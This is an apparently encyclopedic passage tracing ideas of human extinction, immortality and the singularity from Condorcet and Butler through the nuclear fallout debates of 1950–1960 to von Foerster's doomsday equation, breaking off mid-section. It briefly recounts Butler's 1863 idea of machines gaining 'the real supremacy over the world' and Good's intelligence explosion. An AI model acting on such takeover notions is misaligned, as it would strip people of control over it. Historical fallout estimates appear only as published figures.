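# Human extinction, immortality and the technological singularity: how they came to be expected, from the Cold War to 2026

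## What was thinkable before 1945

People have long imagined human extinction and the defeat of ageing and death, but only fairly recently began to forecast them. After 1945, some scientists, philosophers and futurists began to treat both as real possibilities for people then alive. In the 1980s and 1990s, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tied both to the technological singularity, the predicted arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and put dates on it.

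### Extinction, long life and immortality

Human extinction means the death of every human being, whereas the collapse of civilisation leaves survivors. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations population figures from the French demographic institute, gives the world's population as 8.3 billion. A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of them would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because 83 million people would still be alive. Those survivors might or might not be able to rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later term "existential risk" covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

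Claims about longer life need similar care. Life expectancy is an average: the number of years a newborn would live, on average, if the death rates of that year held at every age. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* gives a world figure of 32 years for 1900 and 73 for 2023. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that members of a species are known to reach. The two can move separately. Suppose that half the babies in a town die at birth and everyone else lives to 70. Life expectancy is 35. If doctors save all the babies, it doubles to 70, and the oldest inhabitant is no older than before. (The real gain since 1900 came only partly from falling child mortality.)

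The longest human life on record is Jeanne Calment's, at 122 years. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* reports continuing disagreement over whether that is close to a natural limit. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that there is no fixed limit, since drugs, diet and genetic changes have extended maximum lifespan in animals, but agrees that the average human lifespan is rising while the maximum is not.

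Radical life extension means lengthening life by decades or more beyond the present maximum. In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) contrasted extreme or indefinite extension with the gain of about 30 per cent that more cautious colleagues thought medicine could achieve. A 30 per cent gain would raise an average life of 73 years to about 95, an age many people already reach.

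Immortality here means life with no fixed limit from ageing or disease. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the journalist Bryan Appleyard's phrase for this condition, "medically immortal". Such people could still die by accident or violence, and eventually they probably would. If their risk of death were a constant 1 in 1,000 a year, they would live 1,000 years on average, and about half would die within 700.

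### Two kinds of growth

Many later forecasts rest on curves of growth, and two kinds of curve have very different consequences.

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty, 1,024 after a century and about a million after two centuries. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, however distant. Its rate of increase is proportional to its size (dx/dt = kx).

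In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, the times add up to 20 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 20. The formula is x = 20/(20 − t), and the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = x²/20.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
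|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

For the first ten years the hyperbolic and exponential curves are almost indistinguishable, and with noisy historical data it would be hard to tell which one growth was following. A hyperbola reaches infinity in a particular year. Since no real population or economy can be infinite, something must interrupt the growth before then, though the formula cannot be used to predict what. An exponential curve has no such year, so to get a date from it a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as a computer with the processing power of a brain, and argue that crossing it matters.

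### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" suggests the point where the hyperbola breaks down, but most people who use it mean something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work.

One school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. The strong version of this claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. Change on such a curve keeps getting faster but never reaches a singular point.

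A second view concerns an intelligence explosion, a term from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. Yudkowsky, who belongs to this school, compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement triggers. If the average is 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. Growth is exponential if all rounds take the same time, but if more intelligent designers also work faster, each round is shorter than the last and the process can approach hyperbolic growth.

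In Vinge's version, the technological singularity is the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee beforehand. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody with human intelligence can know what a greater intelligence would do.

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these claims together. The claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's rate of progress in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, denies both that those machines would change the rate and that they would make the outcome unknowable. The claims can be combined consistently by using a trend to date the machines' arrival and extending it no further. But that date is only as reliable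 as the trend, whatever its author believes would happen afterwards.

### Extinction before the bomb

People have told stories about the end of the world for as long as there are records, but Thomas Moynihan argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) that the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old. He distinguishes extinction from apocalypse, which has a moral meaning and normally leaves some form of conscious life, in heaven or in a remade world. Extinction has no such purpose, and the rest of the universe carries on after it.

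On this account, the obstacle to imagining human extinction was a belief that nothing valuable could vanish for good. Aristotle thought that every art and science had been lost and recovered infinitely many times. Lucretius wrote about humankind perishing, but he also wrote that time makes good all losses. In the seventeenth century, many followers of the new astronomy found similar reassurance in supposing that other planets were inhabited, so that the loss of one world would matter little to the whole. As late as the 1780s, Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited.

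Several kinds of evidence gradually weakened this belief, beginning with fossils. The English naturalist John Ray had explained strange fossils as the remains of species still living in unexplored regions. This explanation became harder to maintain as explorers covered more of the world, and by 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. Through demography, people learned to think of humanity as one population that could shrink, and in 1721 Montesquieu wrote of its dying out through infertility. They could also use probability to reason about events with no precedent. Pierre-Simon Laplace observed in 1796 that a collision with a comet was unlikely in any one period but that the chance would accumulate. (A risk of one in a million each year comes to about 63 per cent over a million years.) Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, add the spread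 of atheism and the recognition that humans do not differ in kind from other animals.

Moynihan calls human extinction "unthinkable" in earlier periods, which is probably too strong. His own timeline includes medieval theologians, including William of Ockham, who considered a possible world without human minds and held only that God would never make it. People lacked a reason to expect such a world more than the ability to imagine it. Even Laplace was confident that civilisation would emerge again after a comet impact.

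Novelists took up the subject before most scientists did. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a man named Lionel lives through the last decades of the twenty-first century and sees everyone else die, mainly from a worldwide plague. Moynihan regards it as the first proper depiction of human extinction, because the natural world continues after the people have gone. His earliest example of extinction by human action is from 1844, when the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an overcrowded humanity that exhausts its resources and then blows itself up.

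In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applies Darwin's theory to machines. Butler argued that people select among machines by using them, as nature selects among animals, and that machines were acquiring powers of self-regulation that would serve them as intellect has served people. In time, he wrote, they would hold "the real supremacy over the world". He proposed, half-jokingly, destroying every machine at once.

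In this letter, Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would be "probably better off" for it, because the machines would depend on human labour to feed, repair and reproduce them. Beard and Bronson credit the letter with the first mention of human extinction through self-improving machines, but Butler described a loss of control in which the species survives. Someone who follows Bostrom might still count that as an existential catastrophe.

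H. G. Wells wrote about extinction proper in his 1894 essay *The Extinction Of Man*. He argued from the fossil record that no dominant species is safe, and that no such species was known to have been succeeded by its own descendants. He named four things that might replace or destroy humanity: giant land crabs, man-eating octopuses, migratory ants, and a new disease that would kill "the entire hundred" per cent where earlier plagues had killed ten or thirty. His analogy with earlier species gives good grounds for denying that dominance protects a species, but it can't be used to estimate how soon humans might die out.

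Twenty years later, in *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) imagined a bomb powered by radioactive decay, acknowledging a debt to *The Interpretation of Radium* by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Radioactive substances give off energy slowly as they decay, and Wells supposed that somebody had found how to make the decay violent. In the war chapter (Owl Eyes, *Chapter the Second*), the bomb is a lump of an invented element, Carolinum, and the crew tear off a stud to let in air and start the reaction. Wells called it a "continuing explosive" because, unlike ordinary explosives, it did not spend itself in an instant. A reviewer for Scientific American in May 1914 found the account so definite that it almost persuaded him the bomb existed. The war wrecks the old order and the survivors set about building a better one, so this novel is not about extinction either.

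### Plans against death

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, wrote his history of human progress while hiding from arrest during the Revolution. It was published in 1795, the year after he died in prison. The closing pages, which a modern editor has titled *Progress, Guaranteed*, contain an early secular argument that people could live much longer. Condorcet expected better food, housing and medicine, and an end to both destitution and extreme wealth, to eliminate contagious disease and eventually almost every other illness. People would then die only from accidents or from a slow decay of their vital powers, and the time before that decay began might have no assignable limit.

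Condorcet wrote that "certainly man will not become immortal", but he distinguished two senses in which the increase in the length of life might be "indefinite". It might rise for ever towards a ceiling that it never reaches, for example from 40 to 60, 70, 75 and onwards in halving steps towards 80. Or it might eventually pass any given number, for example by rising one year every decade without end. He said that nobody knew which law applied. The distinction is sound, and a record of past improvement cannot show which law is correct, because both produce a rising line in their early stages. He also had no account of what bodily decay was or how a physician might slow it.

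Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, wanted far more and started from Christian duty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he called on humanity to unite in the "common task" of physically resurrecting, by scientific means, everyone who had ever died. He reasoned that a loved relative, unlike a citizen or a colleague, cannot be replaced, and that a memory is not the person, so anyone who truly loves their forebears must want them back in the flesh. He concluded that the living could not decently, or even possibly, become immortal by themselves. Friends published his writings in 1906 and 1913. Many readers have dismissed the project as an impossible fantasy, and the harshest critics have been fellow Christians. Fedorov taught the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of spaceflight theory, and Moynihan credits the two men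 with the first calls to leave the Earth so that humanity could survive in the long run.

J. D. Bernal, a British physicist in his twenties, came closest to an engineering sketch. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) began with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must choose between his body and his life. Bernal argued that a brain supplied with fresh blood is alive, and that experimenters had already done something similar with a dog. Because nerve impulses are electrical, surgeons could connect the nerves to instruments and motors. The patient would become a brain in a rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart and lungs and a choice of sense organs.

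That would postpone death by three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, until the brain cells failed. Bernal then proposed connecting brains to one another by wireless. Older members of this compound mind would die and be replaced, but their memories would pass into a common stock, and the whole would be immortal "barring cataclysmic accidents". He also thought that synthetic parts could replace brain cells without interrupting consciousness. This resembles what later writers call mind uploading, in which the information in a brain is copied to a computer so that the person continues there, but Bernal's version keeps one continuous brain and replaces it piece by piece. Whether a mind would survive either process is a philosophical question, and Bernal assumed that it would.

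Bernal gave his general scheme, which included colonies in space, "about an even chance" of happening. He supported the figure with a discussion of social trends but no calculation, and gave no date. He also warned that if the scheme succeeded, the altered minority might outgrow everyone else and be "obliged in self-defence to reduce the numbers of the others", or leave them on Earth as the inhabitants of a zoo. His forecast therefore already combined an escape from death with a threat to ordinary humanity, though he expected the threat to come from modified people, while later writers expected it from machines.

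### The position in 1945

Bernal wrote his book before the discovery of nuclear fission, as he noted in a 1968 foreword. Once physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split and set off others, they could see how a bomb like the one Wells had imagined might work. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Beard and Bronson report that his colleagues soon dismissed the idea, but Moynihan notes that scientists later wanted more research before ruling it out with certainty. The bombs dropped on cities in August 1945 killed enough people to make the collapse of a civilisation easy to imagine. Apart from Teller's scenario, though, there was no known way to kill everyone, including people thousands of miles from any target. Historians still dispute when that changed.

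There was also no practical programme against death. Bernal had asked readers to take his account of the mechanised body "rather as a fable", because surgery and biochemistry were not advanced enough to show how it would come about. In 1945, doctors had no treatment for a patient dying of old age, and no way for the patient to wait until one was developed.

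## 1945 to 1963: the hydrogen bomb makes extinction a practical question

In August 1945 hardly anyone expected atomic bombs to end the human species. Between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing an article that warned mankind might perish. But the worst war he described would destroy the large cities and leave small farming communities living as people had in the Dark Ages. In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (2023), the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres treats the article as typical of its time and argues that people began to fear extinction only in 1954, after a hydrogen bomb test.

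An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, whereas a hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, fuses light ones and has no fixed upper limit on its power. American physicists began discussing such a bomb in 1942, and some asked long before 1954 whether it could kill everybody.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Teller worried that a bomb could set off fusion in nitrogen, which makes up 78 per cent of the air. Light nuclei fuse if they are hot enough, and fusion releases heat. If the nitrogen around the bomb fused and released enough heat to make the next layer of air fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the bomb project, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

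The physicist Hans Bethe recalled, in an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he rejected the idea at once and that Teller soon agreed. Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and in 1946 they and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a secret report.

Burning air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it when fast-moving electrons radiate it away, so the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst case, in which every pair of nuclei that touched would react and all the energy would stay where the reaction released it. Even then, they calculated, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but reaching that temperature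 would have required a far larger bomb than any then under consideration. In that much hot air, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would put the fire out.

The three physicists were less sure at the end, where they could not exclude some other, less simple way for the air to burn. Assuming the worst about every unknown number deals well with uncertainty about the numbers, but it does not protect against a process nobody has thought of. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner in physics, made a similar complaint in March 1946 about a planned underwater test. He admitted he was no expert on nuclei, but he found the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak.

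Bethe (1950), in *The Hydrogen Bomb*, gave the public a simpler argument based on size. The sun can keep its nuclear reactions going because radiation takes about 10,000 years to escape from its centre. Jupiter is too small to hold in its heat this way, and the Earth is smaller still, so any nuclear fire here would cool faster than it could burn. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.) These requirements realistically rule out extinction by this route.

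### Szilard's radioactive dust

Konopinski and his co-authors had added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Other scientists at Los Alamos had considered such contamination in 1945. According to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*, they estimated that "10 to 100" hydrogen bombs, each of 10 to 100 megatons, would put the human race in peril. They meant a rise in background radiation large enough to cause widespread cancers and birth defects, not necessarily everyone's death.

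Ordinary atomic bombs looked much less dangerous on this scale. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) calculated how many Nagasaki-type bombs it would take to give everyone in the world a fatal dose of radiation, assuming the debris mixed evenly through the air. The number was so large that it amounted to assigning bombs to individual people. Reines left out any radioactivity the explosions might create in surrounding material.

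These estimates were secret. The public argument began after President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. On 12 February Albert Einstein said that, if the effort succeeded, the "annihilation of any life on earth" through radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere would be technically possible. *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) reprinted his statement with the text of a radio discussion that NBC broadcast on 26 February. The speakers were Bethe, the chemist Harrison Brown, the physicist Frederick Seitz and Leo Szilard. Szilard had worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after reading Wells's novel about atomic bombs, according to the book *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2023).

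Szilard said that endangering life would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs, but that a government could deliberately alter the bombs to produce far more lasting radioactivity. He estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, which would release about 50 tons of neutrons, would be enough to kill everyone on Earth with dust that settled over several years.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, printed the discussion in April with a note by Szilard on his assumptions. If the dust spread evenly over the Earth's surface, a person exposed to it would receive about 10,000 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) by the time it decayed. A dose of 1,000 roentgens would kill if received within a short period, but the lethal dose would be higher if spread over years. Bombs might also burn only part of their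 fuel, so the amount needed could be much larger than 500 tons. He thought the United States could accumulate even 10,000 tons over ten years without noticeably straining its economy.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the dust would spread evenly. To kill everyone, the dose would have to be fatal even in the least contaminated inhabited place, and a worldwide average doesn't show what the dose there would be. Where the dust settled at a tenth of the average density, people would receive about 1,000 roentgens over several years, and according to Szilard's own note, many of them might live. The calculation also did not account for people who stayed indoors or underground.

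Szilard thought that governments might threaten to kill everybody, though he did not suppose that anyone would want to do it. A country about to lose a war could announce that it would set off its bombs if the enemy came any further, and the enemy could hardly risk ignoring the threat. Brown asked whether any nation would prefer universal death to defeat. Szilard said he did not know whether either the Russians or the Americans would.

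None of the others rejected the physics. Brown concluded that it was easier to kill all the people in the world than just a part of them, because nobody could control where the wind took the dust. He called this ironical, and in his summary he softened the claim to "all life on earth, or at least most life". Bethe raised a different danger, radioactive carbon from ordinary hydrogen bombs, and said that it might make life impossible. Szilard replied that this would take a very large number of bombs, and Bethe himself wrote in the April Bulletin that the carbon was not likely to become dangerous even after many explosions. Seitz talked mainly about burns and the arms race.

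The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Time magazine, under the heading of public hysteria, reported that other physicists had responded with "astonishment or distaste". They objected that nobody knew how much continued radiation would kill a person, that a radioactive cloud big enough to cover a continent would be too thin to do much harm, and that winds do not blow steadily in one direction. They conceded that enough bombs might make the whole atmosphere more radioactive, but thought that killing the world's population would take an improbably large amount of material. Science News rejected the warning in an article titled *H-Bomb Is Not End of Life* (1950). In May the physicist Robert Bacher wrote in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950) that some of the warnings described events that were physically possible but too improbable to deserve serious consideration at the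 time.

David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected instead to a "new cult of doom", which he said spread hopelessness and so helped the Communists. Szilard answered that Lilienthal had not called the statements untrue, only frightening. He agreed that nobody should shout about a fire to people already looking for the way out of a theatre, but he opposed keeping the fire secret if the house really was burning. This was a fair reply to Lilienthal, but it did not answer Time's physicists, who had disputed the quantities.

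James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked the quantities and published his results in the Bulletin that October. According to a newspaper summary, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he found that a device that came close to killing everyone would cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion and take perhaps five or ten years to build, so there was no immediate danger. (In the broadcast, Szilard had guessed that the arms race would soon cost the United States $40 billion a year.) Arnold doubted that the device could kill everyone, because some areas would escape the worst of the dust, but he still found it ominous that existing technology came so close.

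Arnold's check supported most of Szilard's claim but rejected the part about extinction. By then the subject was respectable enough for the New York Times to discuss in its weekly science column. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) complained that two practical men were debating when somebody could wipe out the human race, and that the Times had treated the question as a matter of costs and mechanics. Szilard had wanted more than a technical debate, and the historian P. D. Smith reads the broadcast as a dramatic warning about the arms race.

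### Castle Bravo

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in late 1952. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, it tested one that an aircraft could carry. The test, Bravo, was the first in the Operation Castle series. The device's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The Bravo explosion threw some ten million tons of pulverised coral into the air, and radioactive flakes fell over about 7,000 square miles of ocean. Shapiro (1954), who wrote *Experiment in Annihilation* under a pseudonym for fear of McCarthyism, pieced together what followed from press reports. The 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, were eighty or ninety miles away. Ash began to fall on them about two hours after the blast and kept falling for several hours. All developed radiation sickness, and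 the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died. The Americans moved 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel away from nearby atolls. The Atomic Energy Commission called Bravo a "routine atomic test" and said that nobody had burns, although a marine who saw some of the islanders arrive had written to his mother that they had burns.

In the following weeks scientists found traces of fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and Europe. Shapiro, citing a magazine report, noted that some American scientists wondered whether the bomb had briefly ignited hydrogen in the air and the sea. Newsweek's *Where Now, World?* (1954) declared on 29 March that science had devised "the means of man's total destruction".

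Szilard's danger required a government to modify its bombs on purpose and be prepared to carry out a suicidal threat. Bravo changed the argument because its fallout was an accident. If ordinary hydrogen bombs could poison people far from the target, a war might cause extinction without anyone intending it.

The test was weaker evidence that a war would kill everyone than the headlines suggested. Its fallout covered 7,000 square miles, about one eight-thousandth of the world's land. Covering all of that land in the same way, with no overlap, would take about 8,000 such bombs, or 120,000 megatons. The American arsenal peaked at roughly 20,500 megatons in 1960. Finer particles stayed aloft and spread round the world, but they lost much of their radioactivity before they came down. Instruments could detect fallout at levels far below those that would kill anyone.

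### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

The test convinced Russell, among others. In a BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954, he told six or seven million listeners that the best authorities agreed that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race. He then asked Einstein to join him in a public statement by eminent scientists. Einstein agreed in one of the last letters he signed, which Russell received in Paris just after learning of Einstein's death.

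Russell released the statement in London on 9 July 1955, with eleven signatories, most of them physicists. It reused much of the broadcast but weakened the central claim, now saying the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". It also lowered the bomb's stated power from 25,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb to 2,500 times. None of the experts, it added, "will say that the worst results are certain", only that nobody could be sure of avoiding them. The signatories had found that the people who knew most were the most gloomy.

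"Might possibly" is a modest claim, and someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could have signed it. A small chance is enough for the manifesto's argument, which depends on how much humanity would lose. The signatories also argued that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough, since both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. People would therefore have to give up war itself. Many critics accepted the physics but doubted that conclusion.

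### Anders, Jaspers and von Neumann

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that the bomb had begun a new period of history. In 1956 he divided history into three stages. In the first, all human beings were mortal. In the second, which he dated to the Nazi death camps, all were killable. In the third, humankind as a whole was killable. Two years later he was counting years from Hiroshima and called the current one "the Year 13 of the Calamity".

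Anders also tried to explain why people were so calm about it. He argued that they could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. A person can picture and grieve for one death, or perhaps ten, but nobody's feelings grow in proportion when the number is two billion. He concluded that people had a duty to enlarge their imaginations and to be more afraid. Lilienthal had advised the opposite, and neither man had much evidence about whether fear leads people to act or to give up.

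Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who had become one of Germany's best-known philosophers, agreed in 1958 that humanity would perish unless its moral and political life changed. But he thought totalitarian rule was also a danger, because it could take away everything that made life worth living. He therefore would not say that people should accept any tyranny to avoid the bomb. Compton had made the opposite choice in his remark about the Nazis. Extinction is permanent, so the choice depends partly on whether one believes a tyranny would eventually end.

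John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician whose remark about an approaching "singularity" later became famous, had worked on both the atomic and hydrogen bombs. He treated nuclear weapons as one case of a wider problem. In "Can We Survive Technology?", which Fortune published in June 1955, he argued that industrial societies had for two centuries absorbed more powerful technology by spreading it over a larger area. This was no longer possible, because weapons and communications already reached across the whole Earth. He expected climate control to cause similar trouble. A government that darkened distant ice sheets to alter its own weather might also change the harvests of every other country. He also noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

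Von Neumann saw no way to ban only the dangerous technologies, because the same knowledge served useful and harmful purposes. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He recommended patience, flexibility and a long series of small, sensible decisions, and pointed out that humanity had survived severe tests before. That record offers little reassurance, because any species able to look back on its past will find that it has survived so far.

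### Kahn's reply

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, thought that talk of the end of mankind had stopped people from thinking. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he argued that the results of nuclear wars could differ enormously, and that governments could influence the outcome. He illustrated this with a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states".

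| American dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so even in the bottom row some 20 million Americans survive. Kahn expected their descendants to have rebuilt the economy within a century. He reasoned that an enemy would probably destroy the fifty to a hundred largest cities, but that the small towns and the countryside had enough people, skills and industry to rebuild them. He thought that shelters, stockpiles and radiation meters could move the country several rows up the table. He also maintained that most survivors and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives, despite more cancers and birth defects.

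The recovery times of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years look like rounded judgements rather than the output of an economic model. The top half of the table is believable, because Germany and Japan had recovered from comparable losses. The bottom half has no precedent, and Kahn had to assume that the survivors would stay organised enough to run farms, railways and a government. He also did not know that smoke from burning cities might cause cooling, which scientists described only in the 1980s.

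Kahn, however, was answering a different question from Szilard's. If he was badly wrong about recovery, civilisation in the United States might collapse for good, but people would still be alive in places such as Patagonia. He did discuss a device built purely to destroy all human life, which he called a Doomsday Machine, and thought engineers might eventually be able to build one. He rejected it as a deterrent because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, Teller (1962) agreed with Kahn on the main point, writing that Americans who pictured all-out war as the end of mankind had "lost our sense of proportion".

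### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first printed a clock on its cover in June 1947, and has since used the hands' distance from midnight to show the public how alarmed it is. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the clock at seven minutes to midnight because the hands looked good there. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor, moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, and to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear devices. It went back to seven in 1960 and to twelve in 1963, when the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The furthest setting was seventeen minutes, in 1991. In January 2026 the Bulletin's board chose 85 seconds, the closest so far.

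The Doomsday Clock's settings show when well-informed people were worried, but they are not probabilities, because the clock does not specify an event or a period. No rule converts minutes into odds, so three and a half minutes does not necessarily mean twice the danger of seven. Midnight has never meant extinction in particular, and since 2007 the board has considered climate change and other technologies as well as nuclear war. The hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the most dangerous fortnight of the period, because it was over before the editor could respond. Forecasts such as those RAND collected from a panel of experts soon afterwards do give odds of war.

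### When the change came

Historians disagree about when people first took human extinction seriously. Moynihan places the decisive change in the Enlightenment, when people began to give up the belief that nothing of value could vanish for good. Torres emphasizes the years after 1945, and specifically the Bravo test of March 1954. In Torres's account, there were almost no references to human extinction before the test, and they were widespread afterwards. By 1959 the critic Kenneth Tynan had proposed the word "omnicide" for the crime of killing everybody.

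Torres is right about 1945, as Russell's article shows, but 1954 is too late. In 1950 Einstein warned of the annihilation of all life, Szilard estimated on national radio the tonnage it would require, and Arnold published a check of that estimate. The New York Times and Time took up the subject, and Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained of a cult of doom, which suggests that some people already took the danger seriously. The events of 1954 added physical evidence, a much larger public outside the United States, and the idea that extinction might happen by mistake.

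The 1950 debate also partly supports Moynihan. Szilard's critics challenged his assumptions about winds and radiation doses, and his effect on morale. None of the leading critics replied that Providence would prevent extinction, or that people would arise again afterwards, as Laplace had supposed civilisation would. The earlier history had already led them to accept that the species could end permanently. Yet Laplace's comet gave nobody in 1796 a reason to expect extinction in their own lifetime, or anything to do about it. Extinction became a practical possibility between 1950 and 1955.

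Torres also accepts that the fears of those years were exaggerated, since recent studies suggest that even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors. The exact date matters less than either historian implies. Quotations are a poor way to establish it, because anyone who searches a large archive can find supporting ones for almost any year. Counting how often newspapers mentioned the end of the human race each year from 1945 to 1955 would be a better test.

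## 1958 to 1965: runaway growth, the ultraintelligent machine and the first expert forecasts

Von Neumann died in February 1957. The next year his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked on the hydrogen bomb with Teller, published a long memorial article about him. In one sentence Ulam recalled a conversation about how fast technology was advancing and how much it was changing people's lives. He wrote that the trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

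This sentence gives no date or mechanism and does not mention intelligent machines, although many later writers treat it as the first prediction of the technological singularity. It does not predict extinction either, since human affairs could change beyond recognition with everyone still alive. It is also second-hand, because Ulam was summarising a conversation with von Neumann, who had since died and could not correct him.

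"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The hyperbola 1/(t₀ − t) has a different kind of singularity, called a pole, where the value grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Nobody knows whether von Neumann meant the term strictly. If he did, he was describing a future that nobody could predict, rather than one in which some quantity becomes infinite.

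### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Science published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. All three were members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois.

In most species, animals compete for food, so each one leaves fewer surviving offspring as numbers rise. The population then levels off, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people are different because they can communicate, which lets a larger population form larger coalitions against nature and so feed and protect its members better. On this hypothesis, the growth rate per person rises with population.

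Let N be the population and a its growth rate per head, so that dN/dt = aN. If a were constant, growth would be exponential. The authors instead made it increase with N:

a = a₀N^(1/k), and therefore dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

To solve this, it helps to follow the quantity N^(−1/k), which gets smaller as N gets larger. It falls at the constant rate a₀/k, so it must reach zero on a definite date, t₀. Turning it back into a formula for N gives

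N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. As t approaches t₀, the population goes to infinity.

The authors then collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to almost their own day, and chose the three constants that fitted them best. They found t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, k = 0.99 and K = 1.79 × 10¹¹. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so in 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take 33 years and the one after that 17.

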